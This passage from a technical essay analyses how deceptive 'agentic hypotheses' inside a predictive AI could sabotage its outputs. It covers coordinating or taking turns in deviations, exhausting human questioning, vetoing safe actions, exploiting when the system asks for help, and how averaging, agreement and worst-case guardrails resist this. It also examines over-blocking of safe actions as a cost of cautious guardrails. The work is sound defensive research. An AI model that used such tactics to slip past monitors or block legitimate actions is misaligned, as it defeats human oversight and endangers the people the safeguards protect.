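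Neither figure limits errors on ungraded queries. The true answers to those queries never enter the product in the derivation, so an agent can deviate on them any number of times without using any of the budget.

### Would agents deviate together or take turns?

The number of errors depends partly on whether different agents choose the same moment. Christiano and Cohen argued about this in the comments on Cohen's post introducing a system that learns to imitate a person. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) sets out the method. When the system's leading hypotheses disagree about what the person would do, it may ask the person instead of acting.

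Christiano describes a difficult case with N hypotheses, only one of them correct, and N decisions that could be catastrophic. On every decision, one hypothesis gives a different answer from all the others. On one unknown decision, that answer comes from the correct hypothesis, and the others all give the same catastrophic answer. On the rest, the differing answer is wrong. The system can't tell these situations apart, so it has to ask the person N times. If the correct hypothesis and its rivals each have a prior of 2^−100, N is 2^100.

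Cohen agrees that this is possible but calls it "preposterous", at least as a description of early learning. Almost any real observation, such as a paragraph of text, would contradict at least half of the wrong hypotheses that have more weight than the true one. Each question would therefore remove a large fraction of them, and the number of questions would grow only with the logarithm of N. The difficult period comes later, when the surviving wrong hypotheses can predict correctly and deviate only on purpose.

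Cohen expects many of these agents to choose the same moments to deviate, since some opportunities are much better than others. If they all deviate together, one question rules them all out. Taking turns would help them as a group, because it would exhaust the person's willingness to answer. But any agent that went first would be ruled out and gain nothing, so none has a reason to do so.

Christiano replies that a competent agent would avoid a moment when the system is almost certain to notice the disagreement and ask. If the chance of discovery is 99.99 percent at the most valuable moment, the agent does better to choose a less valuable moment when discovery is less likely. He compares the agents to firms that can sell in many countries. If there are more countries than firms, the firms have no reason to crowd into one market until nobody makes a profit.

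This leads Christiano to a pessimistic estimate. Suppose the person will answer a billion questions and there are a billion competent agents whose interests are directly opposed to ours. The damage should be at least as great as the damage from the billionth-best opportunity for sabotage. If it were less, one of the agents would have missed a better opportunity.

Cohen objects that this gets the order wrong. Each agent has to commit to a deviation before the system decides whether to ask, which depends on whether its leading hypotheses disagree. As long as an honest hypothesis remains among the leaders, a deviation at any time triggers a question. An agent might then do better to settle for influencing which action the system picks from those the person might have taken anyway.

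Other participants asked whether the agents could cooperate. Cohen doubts it because they get only one chance, don't interact, and could each benefit from the others' restraint without holding back themselves. One participant suggested that an agent might accept another agent's success if the alternative was almost certain failure. Cohen accepts that some agents would reason this way but expects them to hold little weight, since a world arranged to suit one agent would probably contain little that another values.

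Cohen's point about the order of events is convincing as long as an honest hypothesis stays among the leaders. But it doesn't establish how many questions the person would have to answer, because agents with no good option might still try at different times. That number matters a great deal for a system that has to ask a person, but much less for one that averages.

Suppose 1,023 agents each have almost the same weight as the true hypothesis, and the system learns the true answer after every prediction:

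| When the agents deviate | Times the average gives the truth about one half or less | Most errors from following the heaviest hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 1 | 1 |
| About half of those remaining each time | 10 | 10 |
| One at a time | 1 | 1,023 |

Taking turns is the agents' best strategy against a system that follows the heaviest hypothesis, but it achieves very little against one that averages, because an agent that deviates alone moves the average only by its own small share. To cause the most errors against averaging, the agents would have to split into groups that each hold half of the remaining weight.

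When the agents' total share is small, they are more dangerous to an average if they deviate together than if one deviates alone. If 100 agents hold 0.01 percent each, together they can move an answer by up to one percentage point, while one alone can move it by up to 0.01 points. A single agent could get an action past the 5 percent guardrail only if the honest estimate was between 5 and 5.0005 percent. To have their full combined effect, the agents also have to want the same answer, or their pushes partly cancel.

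Agents that deviate together all lose weight at once if the true answer is later revealed. On an ungraded query they lose none, and they can do it again on the next one. A group that agrees on what it wants from a few unchecked answers is therefore a greater threat to averaging than a long line of agents patiently waiting their turn.

### Harms that need many wrong answers

Bengio and colleagues reply that serious harm usually requires many wrong answers that fit the same plan. Their safety argument covers only harms that require many errors or very large ones, and so are unlikely to follow from one mistaken prediction.

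Bengio and colleagues give the example of a mental-health chatbot whose replies pass through a guardrail. To severely harm many initially healthy users, the chatbot would have to influence each of them gradually over many conversations. With 100 users and 100 critical replies to each, the guardrail would have to misjudge 10,000 replies. They calculate that if each error had a 1 percent chance and the errors were independent, the chance of making all of them would be 10^−20,000. They present this only as an illustration, since their theorem about training doesn't assume independence.

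An agentic hypothesis's errors aren't independent. A single plan can produce all 10,000 low estimates of harm, so a plan that needs many errors isn't much less probable than one that needs few. The limit on how far the agent can move each answer gives better protection.

Suppose the honest estimates for the 10,000 replies are spread evenly between 5 and 15 percent. With a 1 percent share, the agent can get a reply released only if the honest estimate for that reply is below 5.05 percent, which is true of about 50 replies. The other 9,950 stay blocked however well the agent coordinates its answers, so a plan that needs nearly all 10,000 replies to be released fails.

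The chatbot could try other replies until enough of them passed. But most of the replies that passed would have honest estimates below 5 percent, so the guardrail would have released them without the agent's help. In that case the main problem is that individually acceptable steps can add up to something dangerous. A participant in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* makes the related point that a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each action came from a different harmless hypothesis.

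### Harms that need only one

Some harms need only one wrong answer, such as one that gives somebody the missing step in making a toxin, approves a software patch that turns off monitoring, or persuades a town to keep drinking contaminated water. Bengio and colleagues say that escape from human oversight needs many coordinated errors. Their examples of escape include persuading operators to disable monitoring and copying an AI's weights to an outside server. Persuading the operators might take many conversations, but copying the weights could take one command. The number of wrong answers needed would then depend on how many separate checks the command has to pass.

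Averaging still gives good protection against these harms when the honest hypotheses together give a high estimate of the danger. An agent with a 1 percent share can lower that estimate only slightly, so it can't produce the very large error that a single-answer harm would require. The agent could succeed if the honest estimate was close to the threshold, or if the question's context had greatly increased the agent's share.

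The protection is much weaker when the agent needs only one wrongful block. Suppose a guardrail with a threshold of one in a million has to approve an order to evacuate a town below a failing dam. An agent with a 1 percent share can push the estimated harm of evacuating far above that threshold, so the guardrail blocks the order and people stay in the path of the water. People may never learn what would have happened if the town had been evacuated.

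A second system can only catch errors it doesn't share with the first. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues suggest that one Scientist AI could guard another when the stakes are high. That could catch random errors in training, but if both systems approximate the same posterior, the same agentic hypothesis has the same share in each and can cause the same false alarm in both. In the dam example, an engineer who can inspect the dam and overrule the guardrail would be a better check than another copy of the guardrail.

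## Would requiring agreement or assuming the worst do better than averaging?

Averaging gives each hypothesis influence in proportion to its weight. Two stricter rules let any leading hypothesis block an action. Under an agreement rule, the system acts only as far as its leading hypotheses agree, and otherwise asks a person. Under a worst-case rule, a guardrail uses the highest estimate of harm from any hypothesis that is still plausible. Under either rule, an honest hypothesis can block a harmful action even if agentic hypotheses have a thousand times its weight, but an agentic hypothesis can block a safe action just as easily.

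### Acting only where the leading hypotheses agree

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda give an exact version of the agreement rule in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their system learns to imitate a person, so each hypothesis is a model of what that person would do. The designers choose a number, α, that determines how many hypotheses count. At each step, the system does the following:

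1. It ranks the hypotheses by posterior weight, and keeps every hypothesis whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the heavier ones.
2. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis gives.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability. If the hypotheses disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the system asks the person to choose.
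4. If the person chose, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It never treats its own choices as evidence.

Suppose the town wants to imitate the engineer who opens or closes its water supply each morning, and α is 0.01. Three hypotheses about her have weights of 90, 9.5 and 0.5 percent. The system drops the lightest because it has less than 1 percent of the total weight. Of the remaining two, the heavier gives "open" a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.6. The system uses the lower probability for each action, so it opens the supply 60 percent of the time, closes it 20 percent of the time and asks the engineer the other 20 percent of the time.

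A smaller α keeps more hypotheses and makes the system more cautious. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if the true hypothesis has a prior of p, the chance of the system ever dropping it is at most α/p. With a prior of 1 in 1,000 and an α of 1 in 100,000, that chance is at most 1 percent. As long as the system keeps the true hypothesis, it is never more likely to take a given action on its own than the person is to take it.

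This guarantee doesn't require the agents' share of the posterior to be small. Suppose agents hold 99.9 percent of the posterior and the true hypothesis holds 0.1 percent. The agents would almost entirely determine an averaged prediction. With an α of 1 in 100,000, the agreement rule still keeps the true hypothesis, so it accepts no prediction from the agents unless the true hypothesis agrees. If the agents outweighed the true hypothesis by 2^100, as Christiano thinks possible, α would have to be below 2^−100.

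An agent can still shift the outcome a little by choosing what to block. Suppose the engineer opens the supply on half of all mornings, and an agent that wants it open assigns a probability of 0.9 to "open" and 0.1 to "close". The lowest probabilities are then 0.5 for "open" and 0.1 for "close", so the system asks the engineer the remaining 40 percent of the time, and she opens the supply on half of those mornings. The supply therefore opens 70 percent of the time instead of 50 percent.

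The agent's tilt can at most double the chance of any action, because the system takes an action on its own with at most the person's probability, and asking adds at most the same amount again. Something the engineer would do one time in a million happens at most two times in a million. But a plan that needs ten unlikely actions in a row could become up to 2^10 (about 1,000) times as likely.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove a bound for whole sequences of events. An event that would be extremely unlikely with the person in charge stays unlikely with the imitator in charge. But the bound is so loose that, with two possible actions and the values of p and α above, it rules nothing out, even for a single decision, unless the event's original probability has more than a million zeros after the decimal point. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen was 75 percent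 confident that the looseness came from the proof rather than the rule.

### How often the system has to ask

The bound on questions uses the probability q that the system asks at a given step. With A possible actions, the expected sum of q³ over all steps is at most

A × (1/α³) × (24/p + 12)

A step on which the system has an even chance of asking adds one eighth to this sum. Because the sum is finite, the system must ask less and less often, though it may never stop. Designers need α to be well below p, so the bound grows roughly as 1/p⁴. If the true hypothesis starts with a tenth of the weight, the bound is 10,000 times as high.

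In a small simulation in the paper, an imitator asked far fewer questions than the formula's limit while learning to choose restaurants for three clients of a travel agency. Each recommendation specified four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant had a Michelin star, and the imitator had to learn how often each client wanted each feature. It considered about 530,000 hypotheses, with an α of 10^−14. Over 32,768 steps it asked about 487 questions on average, or roughly one for every 25 recommendations. The formula gives a limit of about 2 × 10^50 if all the hypotheses began with equal weight. Clients would quit if their recommendations clearly came from the wrong pattern, but none did in 20 runs.

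None of those hypotheses was agentic, and agents that take turns can force many more questions. In the earlier example of seven saboteurs, each of whom deviates on a different day, a system using the agreement rule asks a question on each of the seven days and makes no errors, while a system that follows the heaviest hypothesis makes seven.

Ignoring any hypothesis that disagrees with all the others would save questions, but Christiano's hard case shows why that is dangerous. Suppose there are eight equally weighted hypotheses and eight days. On seven of the days, the only hypothesis that disagrees is a saboteur, a different one each time. On the other day, it is the true hypothesis, and every remaining saboteur approves a catastrophic action. The system can't tell which day is the dangerous one.

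If the system asks every time, it needs at most seven questions, because by day eight it has ruled out all the saboteurs. It needs fewer if the dangerous day comes early, because the person's answer that day rules out every remaining saboteur at once. If that day is equally likely to be any of the eight, the average is about 4.4 questions. With N hypotheses, the system needs up to N − 1 questions, and about half that on average, which is still far too many if N is 2^100.

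### Kosoy's way to ask less

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, replied to Christiano by sketching a rule that can need far fewer questions. It assumes that the designers know a lower limit, δ, on the true hypothesis's prior and an upper limit, ε, on the agents' combined prior. The sketch covers yes-or-no answers and hypotheses that predict with certainty.

The system first discards every hypothesis with a prior below δ. For each question, it then adds up the prior weight of the remaining hypotheses that predict "yes" and of those that predict "no". It gives the answer with more weight if the difference is greater than ε, or if no remaining hypothesis predicts the other answer. Otherwise it asks the person.

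Agents with a combined weight of at most ε can't create a lead larger than ε. If one answer leads by more than ε, the honest hypotheses must favour it too, so the agents haven't changed the result. Kosoy also assumes that a system containing only the honest hypotheses would be safe, and that asking a question never makes a safe situation unsafe.

Suppose ε is 1 percent and δ is 1 in 10,000. At first, the system asks only when the two sides are within one percentage point of each other, so each answer rules out about half of the surviving weight. After about seven questions, little more than 1 percent is left. From then on, each answer rules out at least one hypothesis with a weight of at least 1 in 10,000, which allows about 100 more questions. The total is a little over 100. In general, it is roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ.

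Kosoy's first assumption excludes Christiano's hard case, which could take almost 10,000 questions with the same δ. The agents hold nearly all the weight there, so ε is close to 1 and ε/δ is again about 10,000. The sketch therefore helps only if the agents don't greatly outweigh the truth. Christiano accepted the sketch for people whose behaviour is predictable, but expected the number of questions to grow with the square of ε/δ if the person acts partly at random, because agents could then make many small shifts instead of one obvious error. In the example, that would mean about 10,000 questions instead of 100.

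Every rule needs some assumptions. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in general a learner either keeps asking its mentor for help or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The rate of asking can fall towards zero if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that could be learned if mistakes were harmless.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes a system that asks for help when its situation is too different from those it has already asked about. An agentic hypothesis can't trigger these requests by disagreeing, because the test compares situations rather than predictions.

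### What if the true hypothesis is missing?

In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Abram Demski accepts that under the agreement rule an agentic hypothesis can only agree with an honest one or block the answer. But this holds only if an accurate, honest hypothesis stays among the leading hypotheses. Demski thinks that condition is unrealistic, because no hypothesis simple enough to use will get everything right about a complicated world.

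In the comments, Demski describes a system that imitates a woman named Sally. One leading hypothesis is honest and happens to be right about Sally's views on flowers, while an agentic one is right about her views on butter. If butter unexpectedly becomes important in Sally's life, the honest hypothesis makes a run of bad predictions and may drop out of the leading group before it can recover. If the remaining leaders are all agentic, they can agree on a harmful action, and the system will take it without asking.

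Cohen replies that the theorem covers the system's whole lifetime, so the α/p chance of losing the true hypothesis already includes a run of bad luck. The true hypothesis can also be present in principle, because a computer can be larger than the person it imitates. If it is absent, Cohen argues, ignorance should affect honest and agentic hypotheses alike. For every agentic hypothesis that knows about butter, there should be an honest one that knows about it too, and only their relative weight matters. A capable learner could also combine one hypothesis's knowledge of butter with another's knowledge of flowers.

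This reply is good for a system that checks every possible hypothesis. Cohen concedes that a less exhaustive search might find the agentic hypothesis about butter and miss its honest counterpart. Demski doubts that a complete search is possible, since even 100 neurons with ten possible settings each would allow 10^100 different people. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda say a main weakness of their results is that the true hypothesis must be among those considered. Another is that choosing α requires an estimate of the true hypothesis's prior, and they have no general advice on how to get one.

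Averaging is less fragile in this respect, because its limit on the agent's influence depends only on w and holds whether or not any hypothesis is true. If the honest hypotheses slowly lose weight, the agent's influence on the average slowly grows. Under the agreement rule, the agents have only a veto while any honest hypothesis remains, but once the last one drops out, they can control the result completely.

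### Using the most alarming plausible estimate

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, applies a similar idea to a guardrail. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well, and nobody knows which member is right. If that member is in the minority, a vote could approve a harmful action, so the safe course is to act on the highest estimate of harm from any member. In practice some theories are more plausible than others, so the guardrail needs a rule for which ones to include.

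For independent data, such as repeated draws from one unchanging source, the guardrail picks the hypothesis H with the largest value of

P(H | D) × P(harm | H, D)

and uses that hypothesis's estimate of harm. Once there is enough data, this estimate is at least as high as the true probability. The proof is short. With enough data, the true hypothesis becomes the heaviest. The chosen hypothesis has at least as large a product as the true one but no more weight, so its estimate of harm must be at least as high.

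The result doesn't specify how much data is enough. It also assumes that no two hypotheses make the same predictions about the data. An agent that copies the true hypothesis's prediction of every observation and lies only about harm breaks this assumption, so no amount of data will make the true hypothesis outweigh it.

Such an agent can block a safer action while failing to block a riskier one. Suppose an honest hypothesis holds 99 percent of the posterior, and an agent with the other 1 percent gives every action a harm probability of 1, so its product of posterior and harm probability is always 0.01. If the honest estimate for an action is 0.5 percent, the honest product is about 0.005. The agent's product is larger, so the guardrail uses the agent's estimate of 100 percent and blocks the action. If the honest estimate is 2 percent, the honest product is about 0.02, so the guardrail uses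 the honest estimate and, with a threshold of 5 percent, releases the action.

For dependent data, where earlier events affect later ones, the true hypothesis may never have the highest posterior. But Bengio, Cohen and colleagues prove that its posterior is unlikely to fall very far. Because the true hypothesis generates the data, 1 divided by its posterior doesn't rise on average, so the posterior has at most a 1 percent chance of ever falling to a hundredth of the prior. If the prior is 1 in 1,000, the posterior has at least a 99 percent chance of never falling below 1 in 100,000.

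This leads to a weak bound and a strong one. For the weak bound, the guardrail divides the largest product of weight and harm by that floor of 1 in 100,000. A hypothesis with 1 percent of the weight and a harm estimate of 0.1 percent is enough to bring the result to 100 percent, so this bound would block almost everything.

For the strong bound, the guardrail keeps the same set of leading hypotheses as the agreement rule, with α below 1 in 100,000, and takes the highest estimate of harm in the set. With at least 99 percent probability, the true chance of harm never exceeds this estimate. If the most probable hypothesis has half of the posterior probability, the set could contain up to about 69,000 hypotheses, any one of which could block an action.

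The strong bound also gives some protection against tampering with the evidence. One hypothesis may predict when harm happens, and another when somebody records it. The two fit the data equally well as long as the records are correct, so with a small enough α, the guardrail will probably keep both. If the hypothesis about real harm counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt to falsify the records.

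A worst-case rule can also close the loophole in the guardrail that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2026. The loophole lets an agent get a harmful answer released by inventing a disaster that would follow if the system withheld it. If the guardrail compares releasing with withholding separately under each leading hypothesis, and blocks the answer when any of them predicts a large increase in harm, the honest hypothesis is enough to block it. If the guardrail instead takes the highest harm estimate for releasing and the highest for withholding, and then compares the two, the invented disaster can still get the answer released.

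### A gambling machine that explodes

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested these guardrails in a game with a ten-armed gambling machine. Each arm has a random set of ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden string of ten bits determines which features pay. An arm's average payout is the number of its features that pay, and each pull adds random noise. If a payout exceeds a limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The limit is roughly the average payout of the best arm in a typical game, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous.

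The player starts by assigning equal probability to all 1,024 possible strings, updates after every pull, and prefers arms with higher expected payouts. An episode lasts up to 25 pulls. The researchers compared guardrails with different thresholds over 10,000 episodes.

The strong worst-case guardrail's performance depended heavily on α. With α close to 1, it kept few hypotheses and rarely blocked anything, and the player often died. With α close to 0, it blocked almost every arm, so the player rarely died but earned little reward. At values in between, it performed much like averaging, sometimes worse on both reward and deaths and sometimes better on both. The guardrail designed for independent data was about as cautious as the strong one with a low α, although the game's data are not independent.

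The game has 1,024 equally likely strings, so the guarantee is meaningful only at a cautious setting, with α below 1/1,024, or about 0.001. In a separate test without a guardrail, the researchers found that risk estimates made with a large α were usually too low for arms with a true explosion risk of 50 percent. The larger values of α that let the player earn more can therefore fail on the most dangerous actions.

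No hypothesis in the game was agentic, so the experiment measures the downside of caution rather than resistance to an agent. An agent would make that downside worse. A guardrail with a low α already blocks most actions because of ordinary disagreement among hypotheses, and an agent could veto the rest.

### What happens after a veto

An agent with a 1 percent share can still block an action under either rule if α is 0.01 or less. It does so by giving the action a probability of 0 under the agreement rule, or a harm probability of 1 under the worst-case rule. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list excessive caution first among their open problems, because a simple theory might fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. They suggest that a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour could help.

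An agent loses much more from a veto under the agreement rule, because the system then asks the person and learns from the answer. If the agent gave the person's choice a probability of 0, the system rules the agent out. Each agent can therefore block a certain answer only once. Under the worst-case rule, a blocked action produces no evidence, so the agent loses no weight and can block the next action too.

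Designers could have a system that follows the worst-case rule ask a person a question, but the person may not know the answer. When the system is imitating the town's engineer, whatever she does is correct by definition. But if the question is whether a new chemical is toxic, her opinion may be wrong, and treating it as the truth could rule out the honest hypothesis.

Even when the person's answer is reliable, an agent can choose when the system asks. Demski considers this the most serious objection to the agreement rule. An agent could make a self-driving car ask for help during an emergency manoeuvre, or use the timing of questions to influence people outside the system. Cohen replies that if a driver called in at the last moment would crash, an accurate imitator of that driver would crash too, whether or not it asked. The remedy is to warn the driver a few seconds early, so that the system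 learns from someone who is paying attention.

Cohen also thinks the timing carries too little information to be dangerous. Choosing one moment out of a million conveys about 20 bits, and the system then discards the agent. Demski isn't convinced that this would stop a clever agent from exploiting the timing. Cohen's argument seems right for a single agent sending a message, but it doesn't help much in an emergency, where the agent needs only a delay. Christiano raises a related worry that if many systems share the same agentic hypothesis, it could stop them all at once, and there might not be enough people to answer their questions.

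Designers can weaken the veto by requiring more than one objection. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) combines several AI models, some of which may be malicious. In each round, the system draws a candidate answer from a randomly chosen model. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the lowest few probabilities the models assign to it, divided by the average over all the models. If the system accepts nothing after a set number of rounds, it gives no answer.

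Suppose two honest models give "open" a probability of 0.9 and "close" 0.1, while a malicious third gives "close" a probability of 1. A rule that uses only the lowest probability for each answer can never answer "open". If the system instead averages the two lowest probabilities for each answer, it answers "open" about 80 percent of the time over five rounds and gives no answer about 2 percent of the time. The chance of a harmful answer is at most five times the average chance for the two safest models.

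This method counts models rather than posterior weight, so it depends on most of them being honest. Training several models on the same data may not produce an honest majority if they all learn the same agentic hypothesis. Kalai and colleagues also warn that even harmless language models may give very different probabilities to the same text, in which case the system often gives no answer. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), also requires the group to keep producing answers and excludes models it identifies as unsafe for a task.

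For an agent with a 1 percent share, the stricter rules offer little extra protection against harmful actions. Averaging with a threshold of 5 percent already stops any action whose honest risk is above about 5.05 percent, while a veto lets the agent block far more safe actions. The stricter rules help more when the agents' share could be large. With a 50 percent share, agents can get an averaging guardrail to allow actions with an honest risk of up to 10 percent, and with a 90 percent share, up to 50 percent. If α is small enough to keep the true hypothesis among the leaders, its veto would still stop those actions. Requiring agreement is therefore better when the share is uncertain and a competent person has time to answer, and averaging is better when the share is small and delay is dangerous.

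The table compares the rules for an agent with a 1 percent share. It assumes a guardrail threshold of 5 percent where one applies, an α small enough to include the agent, and a true hypothesis that stays among the leaders.

| Rule | Getting a harmful action through | Blocking a safe action | What a block costs the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample once | 1% chance of controlling every answer | The same 1% chance | Nothing |
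| Average | Only if the honest risk is between 5% and 5.05% | Only if the honest risk is between 4.04% and 5% | Nothing, unless somebody learns the true answer |
| Agreement | Can at most double the chance of an action the person might take | Can send any action to the person | Loses weight if the person's choice contradicts it |
| Worst case | Cannot do it | Can block any action | Nothing, unless somebody learns the true answer |

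## Do trained networks average over hypotheses at all?

Trained networks can average over hypotheses, but ordinary training doesn't require it, and language models do it only roughly. The limit on an agent's influence applies to the exact average, which nobody can calculate for a realistic set of hypotheses. If a network's answer is always within δ of the exact average, it is within w + δ of the honest remainder, where w is the agentic share. With an agentic share of 1 percent and a network error of up to 3 percentage points, the answer can differ from the honest remainder by up to 4 points, with up to 3 of those coming from the network's error.

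The error can also be much larger. A network that has converged on one agentic hypothesis gives that hypothesis's answers, no matter how little weight the hypothesis has in the exact posterior.

### Does training search for a single hypothesis?

In his exchange with Kosoy about her rule for asking a person less often, Christiano said he thinks that training a neural network resembles a search for the single most probable hypothesis, and that efficient algorithms will tend to run one hypothesis most of the time instead of all of them. Running enough hypotheses for Kosoy's rule could multiply the compute needed for each prediction by the ratio of the agents' weight to the true hypothesis's weight.

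Kosoy answered that an efficient algorithm can probably consider several plausible hypotheses. The agentic hypothesis is an example, because its agent has to think about both its own world and the one it wants to mislead. Christiano replied that the agent may need only a short list, whereas the predictor has to search widely enough to find every serious candidate. Kosoy thought it would be enough not to miss the true one. Suggestions included training many networks from different random starting points, and training a second network to give the opposite prediction and comparing how easily the two learn. Kosoy didn't think any of these ideas was close to a solution.

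A single network can represent several hypotheses, though. Suppose a network learns from the records of 10,000 towns, some of which have broken water sensors. The usual training objective rewards it for giving each next report the right probability. After four "clean" reports from a town, its best forecast averages the predictions for a working sensor and a broken one, weighted by how common each is among towns with that record. Baker and colleagues trained small transformers on a known mixture of tasks, and the transformers learned to average in this way.

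This works because the answer differs from town to town, so a network that always assumes a working sensor scores worse. The same is not true of explanations of the whole dataset. The hypothesis that a saboteur controls all 10,000 sensors and has reported faithfully so far predicts every training example as well as the honest hypothesis does. A network can follow either one, or average over both, and get the same score. As Bengio and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper, standard training therefore does not reward a network for keeping both.

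### Training a generator to cover every plausible theory

Most earlier work on Bayesian neural networks tried to represent a probability distribution over a network's weights. Bengio and colleagues instead propose changing the training objective so that one network writes out theories, each with a frequency that matches its posterior probability.

A *GFlowNet* (generative flow network) is one way to train such a generator. It builds an object step by step, for example by adding one arrow at a time to a diagram of causes and effects. Training requires only a score for each finished object, here the theory's prior times its likelihood. This avoids adding up the scores of all possible theories, which is the infeasible part of Bayes' rule.

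In the water example, the scores are 0.0313 for the broken sensor, 0.3215 for the working sensor and 0.0100 for the saboteur. A system trained to find the highest score would end up producing only the working sensor. A GFlowNet also learns an extra number, Z, and adjusts itself until every theory satisfies

Z × (probability of generating the theory) = score

This is the simplest case, in which each theory can be built in only one way. The probabilities must add up to 1, so Z must equal the sum of the scores, 0.3628. A perfectly trained generator then produces the working sensor 88.6 percent of the time, the broken sensor 8.6 percent and the saboteur 2.8 percent. The saboteur's share is exactly its posterior probability.

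A second network can learn to answer questions from these theories. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2023) describes training it on sampled theories with a squared-error penalty. When the targets vary, the single answer that minimizes squared error is their mean. In the water example, the target is 0.9 in 88.6 percent of cases, 0.5 in 8.6 percent and 0 in the rest, so the network's best answer is 0.84. It learns this average without going through the theories again for each question.

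The same paper compares a GFlowNet's probability for each causal arrow with the exact value and finds a close match. This check requires the exact posterior, but the number of possible causal diagrams without loops grows from 29,281 with five variables to about 4 × 10^18 with ten. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have tried these methods only on specialised theories, which are short enough for a network much smaller than today's leading models to generate.

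In larger problems, the generator may never find some of the good theories, because it learns a theory's score only by trying it. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a nearly blind person who has to map every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. The person may miss a mountain, or find one and get its shape wrong. According to *Generative Flow Networks* (2025), simple strategies such as taking an occasional random step probably won't find all the peaks in very large spaces.

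The effect on safety depends on which theory the generator misses. If it misses the agentic theories, the agent has no influence. But suppose one honest theory holds 90 percent of the posterior, another holds 9 percent and an agentic theory holds 1 percent. If the generator misses the largest one, the agentic theory's share rises from 1 percent to 10 percent. And if the missing theory was the only one that predicted some harm, the system gives no warning of that harm, even if the agent does nothing.

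Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the generator every existing scientific theory to evaluate, so that it at least doesn't miss anything scientists have already proposed. This should also help keep the agentic share down, because few scientific theories involve somebody choosing the data to influence a forecast.

### Averaging over 20 explanations

A system can also average over a few explanations when it is asked a question. In the 2026 design, the Explainer proposes a small set of relevant statements. The Predictor samples whether each statement is true and answers the question given those samples. The system can repeat this several times and return the mean of the answers, which Bengio and colleagues expect to be more accurate than the network's immediate answer.

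A small sample can give an agent much more than its share of the posterior. Suppose each draw selects one complete hypothesis in proportion to the posterior, and agentic hypotheses make up 1 percent of it. With 20 draws, the chance that at least one is agentic is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18 percent. In those runs, agentic hypotheses make up at least 5 percent of the average. Their share across all runs still averages 1 percent, because they have no influence in the other 82 percent.

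| Number of draws | Chance that at least one is agentic | Share of the average held by one draw | Chance that agentic draws hold 5% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| 20 | 18% | 5% | 18% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 0.1% | less than 10^-18 |

With one draw, the system is sampling once, and the agent has a 1 percent chance of controlling the answer.

An agent can cause many more false alarms with 20 draws than under exact averaging. If one draw is agentic and gives harm a probability of 1, the average is at least 5 percent, so a guardrail with a 5 percent threshold blocks the action however safe it is. Under exact averaging, the agent could block only actions with an honest estimate above 4.04 percent. Sampling adds much less to the agent's ability to hide harm. One agentic draw can get an action released if the honest estimate is below 5.26 percent, compared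 with 5.05 percent under exact averaging.

A small sample can also miss a danger when the predictive model contains no agent. Suppose honest hypotheses with 6 percent of the posterior predict certain harm and all the others predict none. The exact average probability of harm is 6 percent, so the guardrail should block the action. But there is a 29 percent chance that none of 20 sampled hypotheses predicts harm, in which case the guardrail estimates zero risk. If an AI agent can resubmit a blocked action and get new draws each time, it has an 82 percent chance of getting the action through within five attempts. Reusing the earlier draws for a repeated request would stop the agent from gaining anything by resubmitting.

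These figures assume that each draw specifies the whole hypothesis. The Explainer's statements usually leave much of it unspecified, and the Predictor has to average over the unspecified part. If none of the statements bears on a saboteur, the saboteur keeps roughly its 1 percent share within every draw, and the result is closer to the exact average.

The sampler may also propose some kinds of hypothesis too often. Suppose it proposes agentic hypotheses 10 percent of the time, although their posterior probability is 1 percent. A simple mean then gives them ten times too much influence. Importance weighting, the standard correction, weights each draw by its posterior probability divided by the probability of proposing it. Agentic draws then count 0.1 each and honest draws 1.1. If two of the 20 draws are agentic, their weights sum to 0.2 out of a total of 20, which is the correct 1 percent.

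The correction works less well for hypotheses that the sampler proposes too rarely. If it proposes agentic hypotheses only 0.1 percent of the time, one appears in about 2 percent of runs, but in those runs it is counted ten times and makes up about 35 percent of the average. Reweighting can't add a hypothesis that the sampler never proposes.

In the 2026 design, the Predictor does some of this correcting because it judges whether each proposed statement is true. If the Explainer suggests sabotage too often, the Predictor may reject that suggestion more often. To reduce omissions, Bengio and colleagues require the Explainer to consider the truth of any claim that the question reports. If the records show that an engineer wrote "the filter is new", the system has to consider whether the filter really is new. This requirement doesn't help with a danger that nobody has mentioned.

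### How closely language models follow Bayes' rule

Most of the evidence about large networks comes from language models, which learn differently from the proposed Predictor. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) reports some of the most direct tests.

They first tested whether three models gave consistent probabilities for future events, using ten scenarios for each of three rules. Two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. An event can't be more probable than a broader event that includes it. The probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes that cover every case must add up to 1. Breaking any of these rules allows a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. For example, someone who gives the only two possible outcomes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 should be willing to pay 1.10 for a pair of bets that returns exactly 1.

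When the researchers asked each question in a separate chat, almost every combination of model and rule allowed a Dutch book in more than half the scenarios. When they asked related questions in one chat, the rate fell to 10 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemma 4 31B allowed a Dutch book in only one of 30 scenarios.

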